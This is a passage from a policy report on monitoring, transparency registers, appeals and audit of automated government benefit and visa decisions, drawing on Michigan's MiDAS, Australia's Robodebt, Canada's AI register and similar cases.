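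| How often | What the report covers | Threshold | What the accountable official must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Age of undecided claims | More than 100 claims older than 20 working days | Add staff or approve provisional payments |
| Monthly | 333 randomly chosen grants | 13 or more wrong | Find the cause or suspend the rule behind it |
| Monthly | Known faults | Any fault affecting payments that is still open after 30 days | Stop the affected results or sign a reason for continuing |
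| Quarterly | 50 planted errors | Reviewers catch 22 or fewer | Give reviewers more time or stop automated refusals |
| Quarterly | Error rates by group | One group's rate is twice another's, beyond what chance explains | Order a replay of the group's cases |
| As they arrive | Appeal rulings | Two reversals on the same legal ground | Get final legal advice and publish the answer |

Reading 4,000 random grants a year gives a monthly sample of about 333. If 2% of grants are wrong, a month's sample should contain six or seven errors. At that rate, an alarm set at 13 errors would go off by chance about once in four years. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off within two months about four times in five. A threshold of eight would detect the change sooner, but it would also go off in about one normal month in three, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

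The system owner prepares these reports, but the internal auditor should draw the samples and see every threshold the system crosses. The agency also needs a default for when an official does not respond. For example, if she has not replied in writing within ten working days, the results in question could stop automatically until she does. Such a default could have ended Australia's unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments months earlier.

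### Canada's duty and its AI register

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to "report publicly on system effectiveness and efficiency", according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says departments must also document their systems' decisions, partly to support monitoring and reporting.

The duty is weaker than it sounds because departments lack guidance on what effectiveness means. In September 2025, more than five years after new systems had to comply, GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page, still listed guidance on reporting as "Upcoming". The page describes the duty as covering a system's success in meeting programme objectives. If the objective was to decide claims within ten days, a department could argue that publishing its processing times was enough.

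In November 2025 the government also released its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, such as tools that summarise documents or search case law, and 44% were still in development. Only 21% used personal information, but another 24% of entries did not specify their data practices.

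The register has a field for results, where many entries give an aim, such as reducing workload or managing a backlog, and some describe a system as accurate or reliable without mentioning its limits. The entry for a tool that verifies identity documents says only that it works automatically "when certain criteria are met". Entries seldom explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise failures.

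The omissions matter most for systems that affect people directly. The border agency's SSAName3 flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller could learn that the tool exists, but not whether an officer has to act on a flag or how often the tool matches the wrong name.

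Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, and did not find it by name. They can't tell whether the department left it out or listed it under another description. The department has said that Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, which would explain why an AI register doesn't list it. But a visa applicant would care about how the tool affects the decision, whether or not it uses AI.

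The researchers coded the text of the entries and did not examine the systems, so the study can't show that officers are badly trained, only that the public can't find out whether they are. The researchers also chose which themes to look for, and another team might have emphasised different gaps. To support their concern about missing assessments, they cite a Western University research group's finding that only 4% of the 303 automated tools it had identified in Canada had a publicly available government assessment.

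### Registers in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands

The UK government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. Departments later published more records, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 by January 2025.

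A record can also leave out information outsiders need to judge the tool, as the DWP's record of its model for Universal Credit advances does. In 2024 the department's fairness analysis of that model found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected for investigation. The department had not tested for bias by race, sex or religion, among other characteristics. The public learned of the analysis through Public Law Project's freedom of information request.

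American agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI since a presidential order of December 2020. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, which labelled 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. For those 227, agencies were asked, among other things, whether they had tested the system in real conditions, but they could answer yes without giving an error rate. Early inventories were also unreliable. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only five of the 20 agencies it reviewed had complete information on every use.

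The Dutch government opened a register of its algorithms, both simple ones and AI, in December 2022 but did not make registration compulsory. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and for 35% of those in use they didn't know whether the system performed as expected. Compulsory registration would not fix that unless agencies also measured how their systems perform.

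### Australia's disclosure review and privacy duty

Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, reports in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that only four of 23 agencies disclosed their automated decisions. The regulator identified 64 statutes that authorise such decisions, then searched the agencies' websites in October 2025 as a member of the public might. Nine other agencies mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automation.

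The resulting disclosure rate of 17% is easy to misread, because an agency with the power to automate decisions may not use it, and the regulator did not ask whether each agency did. It found outside evidence that two more agencies were probably automating decisions, so four of the six known or probable users disclosed it. Nobody outside the other 17 can tell whether they have nothing to disclose or have failed to disclose it. The regulator therefore wants every authorised agency to state whether it uses the power.

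Some of the disclosures were useful. Veterans' Affairs listed the laws that let it automate, and the tax office published a readable case study about tax credits on dividends. However, the regulator found that none of the four made clear how it used automation in practice.

Under Australian freedom of information law, an agency must not let a person be harmed by a rule it should have published but didn't, if she could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing the rule. In the invented example, the widow might have supplied her tax number if she had known that the agency matched people by name and birth date. She would still have to show that the number would have prevented the wrong match.

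The regulator's draft guidelines now refer to its recommendations on publishing policies, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*. The Attorney-General's Department more cautiously says the law "may require" agencies to disclose automated decisions.

A privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026 is more specific. According to the Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), it applies when a computer program uses someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision is likely to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

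An organisation that meets all three must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone and which they contribute to. The OAIC published guidance on 30 September (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). It covers rule-based software and names access to government benefits as an example, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). Even a spreadsheet with formulas could count. Organisations may leave out commercially confidential information only if publishing it could harm commercial interests, not merely attract criticism (Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, 2026). Breaches can lead to civil penalties.

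The duty would cover the invented allowance in Australia and would have covered Robodebt's averaging program. But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, so the widow would learn that software compares her application with tax records, but not how often the software picks the wrong record. The Law Council considers privacy law too limited for the task. It wants binding rules requiring agencies to audit, test and report on their systems, and to publish the assessment that justified each one.

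### Gaming, secrecy and unread reports

Targets for error rates can lead agencies to distort how they measure errors. SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food, estimates each state's payment errors from a random sample that the state itself reviews. The federal government used to pay bonuses to states with low rates, and it penalises those with high ones. Several states hired a consultant who, according to the Justice Department, taught their reviewers to keep errors out of the results. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle the claims in 2017. The Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not trust the data.

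The states were measuring their own performance and could earn bonuses for good results. An agency can reduce the risk of bias by having the audit office draw the sample and recheck some of the files, and by not tying bonuses to the results. It should also never set a target for only one kind of error. A manager with a target only for wrong grants would have a reason to refuse every doubtful claim, because that is the quickest way to meet that target.

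Agencies that run fraud checks argue that publishing figures helps people cheat. That risk justifies keeping a model's exact cut-off secret, and perhaps also a type of fraud that the model usually misses, but it doesn't justify withholding how many people the model flags, how many of them turn out to be honest, how long they wait or how these figures differ by group. A dishonest applicant gains nothing from learning that 85% of flagged claims are genuine. Agencies can give the secret details to the audit office in confidence, provided the office may publish its conclusion.

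A stronger objection is that nobody reads such reports. In a survey by the Australian regulator, 86% of people thought government should report publicly on the technology it uses to inform decisions, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026), but few of them will ever open a register. Das and colleagues warn that partial disclosure can make a government look accountable without giving people a way to challenge anything.

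A report can be useful even if few people read it, as long as those readers can scrutinise it. One charity's lawyers brought the DWP's fairness analysis to public attention. Because the Dutch register existed, auditors could compare it with the systems in use and show how few it listed. Journalists, auditors and charities need complete, downloadable data that uses the same definitions every year. Applicants need much less information, and they need it when a decision affects them. For example, the allowance's refusal letter could state that the agency checked 400 of last year's final refusals and found 17 wrong, and explain on the same page how to ask for a review.

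## Reviewing and correcting decisions after they are made

A widow who is refused heating money needs more than the agency's error rate in her refusal letter. To challenge the decision, she needs to know that software compared her application with the registers and which fact led to the refusal. She also needs time to reply, money while she waits, and a reviewer who can make a new decision.

### What a person needs to challenge a result

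If the widow's letter gave only "income above the ceiling" as the reason, she might assume that an official had looked at her pension and found it too high. A more useful letter would explain that software had found an income of €31,400 in the tax register and added it to her pension of €14,200. She would see at once that she has no such income.

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission wanted people to know when an automated system makes a decision about them and how to challenge it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An applicant who knows that software matched them to a record has a reason to ask whether the record is theirs.

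Inadequate notices can also lead to lawsuits. Michigan used to automatically disqualify anyone with an outstanding felony warrant from food aid. Recipients argued that the notices ending their aid violated federal law and the Constitution, and the district court ruled for them, according to Judge Daughtrey's opinion in *Barry v. Lyon*.

A deadline of about 30 days to appeal is workable if the person receives the decision letter. In July 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency decided that Teddy Broe, a former benefit recipient, had not been entitled to his benefits, and it sent the notice to an online account he no longer opened. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that he appealed when he learned of the debt, in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as too late, but in November it decided that he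 had been right. Agencies also need a deadline for deciding appeals, because some benefits, such as a winter heating allowance, are needed at a particular time.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. That doesn't help a new applicant like the widow, who has no payment to continue. The agency could pay applicants provisionally while they appeal. In an invented example, 400 refused households appeal and 80 win. Paying each household €300 would cost €120,000, of which €96,000 would go to households that lose. Some of those households could not repay it, and the offer might attract hopeless appeals. The agency could limit the risk by paying only households that qualified last winter or that dispute a specific fact, such as whose income the agency used.

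### A new decision or another run

A reviewer who can substitute a new decision can open the tax register, see the wrong date of birth and grant the widow's claim the same morning. If the reviewer can only order the system to run again, the same joined record would go through the same software release, which would again total €45,600 and recommend refusal. Rerunning the system helps only if someone has first corrected the data or the rule. In Australia's aged care system, reviewers can correct the answers that go into the formula but must accept the level it produces.

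Sending a case back to the agency is sometimes right. For example, if no official ever considered a widow's hardship, a judge may reasonably want an official to do it first. But the order should then name the error, set a date for the new decision and stop the agency from collecting money in the meantime.

Grant Bauserman, another Michigan claimant, had none of that protection. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while his protest was still unresolved. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency found that he had been entitled to his benefits and declared its earlier findings "null and void". It subsequently returned the money.

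### How applicants experience Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department gives reasons when it refuses a visitor visa, but applicants struggle to use them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents on the department's triage software with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically accepts some applicants as eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis. The department's impact assessment rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Peer reviewers at the National Research Council praised the decision-tree model for its transparency.

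The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums in September 2025 and used software to group them by topic. They closely read the three groups about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. In one post, a traveller who wanted to change planes in Canada had declared C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. The refusal letter described his assets as "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The passage quoted in the post did not say how much would have been enough, so his friend asked forum users to guess the amount.

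Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official account and what applicants experience. Applicants cannot examine the model as people inside government can, so they have to infer its criteria from other people's results. Inferring them this way works worst for those with unusual cases, who find few similar stories, and it may tempt other applicants to misrepresent their circumstances. Applicants also suspect that their passport, or a US visa, affects how long they wait.

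The third gap is that the impact assessment treats refusals as reversible without accounting for delay. One woman whose parents had been refused visas was expecting a baby in November, so a visa granted in December would have come too late for the birth. A score based on whether the government can undo a decision does not measure this kind of harm.

The study provides better evidence about letters and waiting than about the algorithm. Reddit users are not a representative sample, deleted posts are missing, and the applicants could not tell whether the software had affected their own cases. Some of the delays and vague reasons probably came from officers or from the volume of applications. The posts show that applicants suspect unequal treatment by nationality, but they do not show whether it happens.

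### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Until August 2015, the software could accuse a person of fraud, impose the penalty and start collecting the money with no official involved.

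MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' reports and records from employers and government agencies. If claimants had reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they earned something, MiDAS automatically determined that they had committed fraud, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The software sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had deliberately given false information, but did not explain why the agency suspected this. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a fraud finding.

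The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system searched six years back, so some questionnaires went to the dormant online accounts of people whose benefits had ended. A finding became final if nobody protested within 30 days. The agency could then garnish wages and seize tax refunds.

Many accusations depended on the kind of income averaging that made Robodebt unlawful. The agency spread a claimant's wages over the whole quarter, so people who had worked only part of it could appear to have hidden income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

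The agency corrected the cases by going back through them itself, without waiting for people to appeal. In 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 93% of the findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Congressman Sander Levin, who had requested the inquiry, then called for a review of every case (Michigan Public (2016)). The agency finished in August 2017 and published these results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

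| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The often-quoted 93% describes only the first batch. A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said in most cases people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. That is the agency's own account of its mistakes, but it fits a system that treated a discrepancy as proof of intent.

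The investigators were wrong less often than the software, though the cases sent to them may have been different. Their error rate was still very high, partly because they relied on the same faulty method of averaging wages. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings made with some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals concerned averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

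In its review of these cases, the agency sensibly reversed the finding unless the employer supplied week-by-week wage figures, so missing evidence counted in the claimant's favour. Australia's employment department did the opposite when it asked jobseekers to find old records before it compensated them.

The agency refunded about $20.8 million. Most people whose findings it reversed were probably owed nothing, because it had often collected no money from them. By May 2017, only 13% of the reversals in the second batch had led to a refund. In February 2019, the state was still looking for about 500 people it owed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, 2017).

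Claimants sued in federal and state courts. A 2017 federal settlement committed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to keep trained staff in charge of fraud findings, send notices by post as well as email, and delay collection during appeals. Most of this was already its practice, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

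Another federal lawsuit sought to hold officials personally liable. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the two supervisors who remained in the case were immune. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly made that procedure unlawful. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. The agency's director had been moved to "special projects" in 2017.

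Bauserman's class action brought compensation for only some of the people accused. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that claimants had six months to sue from the day the state first took their money. In 2022 it held, four to three, that they could claim damages for a violation of due process because the ordinary benefits appeals were not an adequate remedy. Two dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that let courts award damages in some cases, but found that these claims did not meet it.

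The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The class had about 3,000 members, although about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused (University of Michigan (2024)). The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 per member before lawyers' fees. Because Bauserman sued in September 2015, anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 2015 was too late to claim.

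### The errors that appeals miss

In the invented allowance, 18,440 refusals remain after human review, and 800 of them are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused households appeals, the tribunal sees 80. Suppose 320 households that the agency refused correctly also appeal, and the tribunal decides every case rightly. The figures then point in two directions:

| Figure | Value | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
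|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | 80 | The agency made only 80 mistakes |
| Reversal rate | 20% | One refusal in five was wrong |
| Wrong refusals among all final refusals | 800, or 4.3% | (This is the true figure) |

Neither appeal figure is enough to work out the true one, because both depend on who appeals. If the agency wrote clearer letters and one in five wrongly refused households appealed, the tribunal would hear 160 of these cases. Successful appeals would double although the decisions were no worse. A manager who had to reduce successful appeals could do so most easily by making the letters less clear.

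Michigan's numbers are close to the invented figures. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, and 62,784 went unchallenged, so only about 7% were appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

The agency could still have seen a warning in the outcomes of those appeals. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a union federation's critical account, reports that the state auditor found only 8% of fraud determinations survived an appeal. An agency with a reversal rate that high should check a random sample of the cases nobody appealed. It can then compare the sample with the appeals to estimate what share of wrongly refused people appeal, and whether that share is lower in some districts or among disabled people.

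### What each body can see and order

The powers below vary between countries, but the pattern is common:

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | The agency's file and the live registers | A new decision, if the reviewer is a delegate | Michigan's staff reversed 43,928 findings |
| Tribunal | One case, with evidence from both sides | Often a new decision in that case | A Michigan judge heard the agency concede that a claimant had committed no fraud |
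| Court | What the parties disclose, for one person or a class | Cancelled decisions, an end to a practice, sometimes damages | The *Bauserman* rulings led to a settlement |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and internal papers across an agency | Usually nothing, only recommendations | Australia's aged care department merely "noted" one |
| Auditor | Records and systems, including undisputed cases | Documents, but usually no changes to decisions | Michigan's auditor criticised MiDAS in 2016 |
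| Legislature | What officials, auditors and constituents report | New laws, money and testimony, but not one person's grant | A congressman pressed for the full review |

In the tribunal example, reported by Government Technology, the agency's representative confirmed that the claimant, Kester, had truthfully reported leaving his job shortly before MiDAS started. The software had apparently never received that report. The judge could deal with Kester's case but couldn't tell from Kester's file how many other people's reports were missing.

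Court cases can cover more people but take years. Tennessee's Medicaid agency launched a computerised eligibility system in March 2019, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the agency had violated the Medicaid Act and due process (U.S. District Court, 2024).

Auditors can examine cases that nobody disputes, including errors in people's favour. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022 (WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023)). But the state constitution provides for "post audits", which take place after the event (quoted in the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Children's Protective Services Investigations* (2018)). The auditor's report on MiDAS appeared in February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped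 the automatic accusations.

### Proposals for a standing audit body

The Robodebt commission's recommendation 17.2 left open whether a new body or an existing one should audit automated decisions.

The argument for a new body is that no existing one routinely tests whether automated decisions are correct. Australia's audit office has so far examined how automated tools are governed and is still building the skills to test them, and the Ombudsman's aged care investigation didn't measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. A specialist body could take a random sample of decisions from every agency, rework them by hand and publish comparable error rates.

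Reviewing 400 refusals a year from each of 40 systems would be affordable. At 30 minutes a file, it would take 8,000 hours, or five to six reviewers, plus some engineers. Specialists might also recognise a fault that had already appeared elsewhere. Michigan stopped its automatic accusations in the year Australia's Robodebt scheme began, and its reversals were public while Australia was still averaging incomes.

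Supporters of existing bodies can reply that a specialist in automation would have too narrow a scope. In Michigan, nearly half of the findings handled by investigators were wrong too, and an auditor of benefit decisions would examine those along with the computer's. Auditors and ombudsmen already have legal powers to obtain documents and a reputation that a new body would need years to earn. A new body would also compete with them for the few people who can test automated systems. The Netherlands chose an arrangement between the two. Since 2023, a unit in its data protection authority has coordinated the work of the regulators that supervise algorithms.

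A further objection is that an agency can continue a practice after an oversight body has found it faulty. Robodebt continued after tribunal members rejected its use of averaged income to calculate debts, and it would probably have continued if another body that could only recommend changes had also objected.

Where an auditor can already inspect any agency's systems, giving it engineers is probably quicker than passing a law to create a new body. A new body makes more sense where auditors are allowed to examine only spending. Either would need a way to make agencies respond. For example, an agency could have 30 days after an adverse finding to stop making the disputed decisions or publish its reasons for continuing. If it did neither, the auditor could ask a court to suspend those decisions. The court's order should cover only refusals, debts and cancellations, so that people whose claims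 the system grants still get their money.
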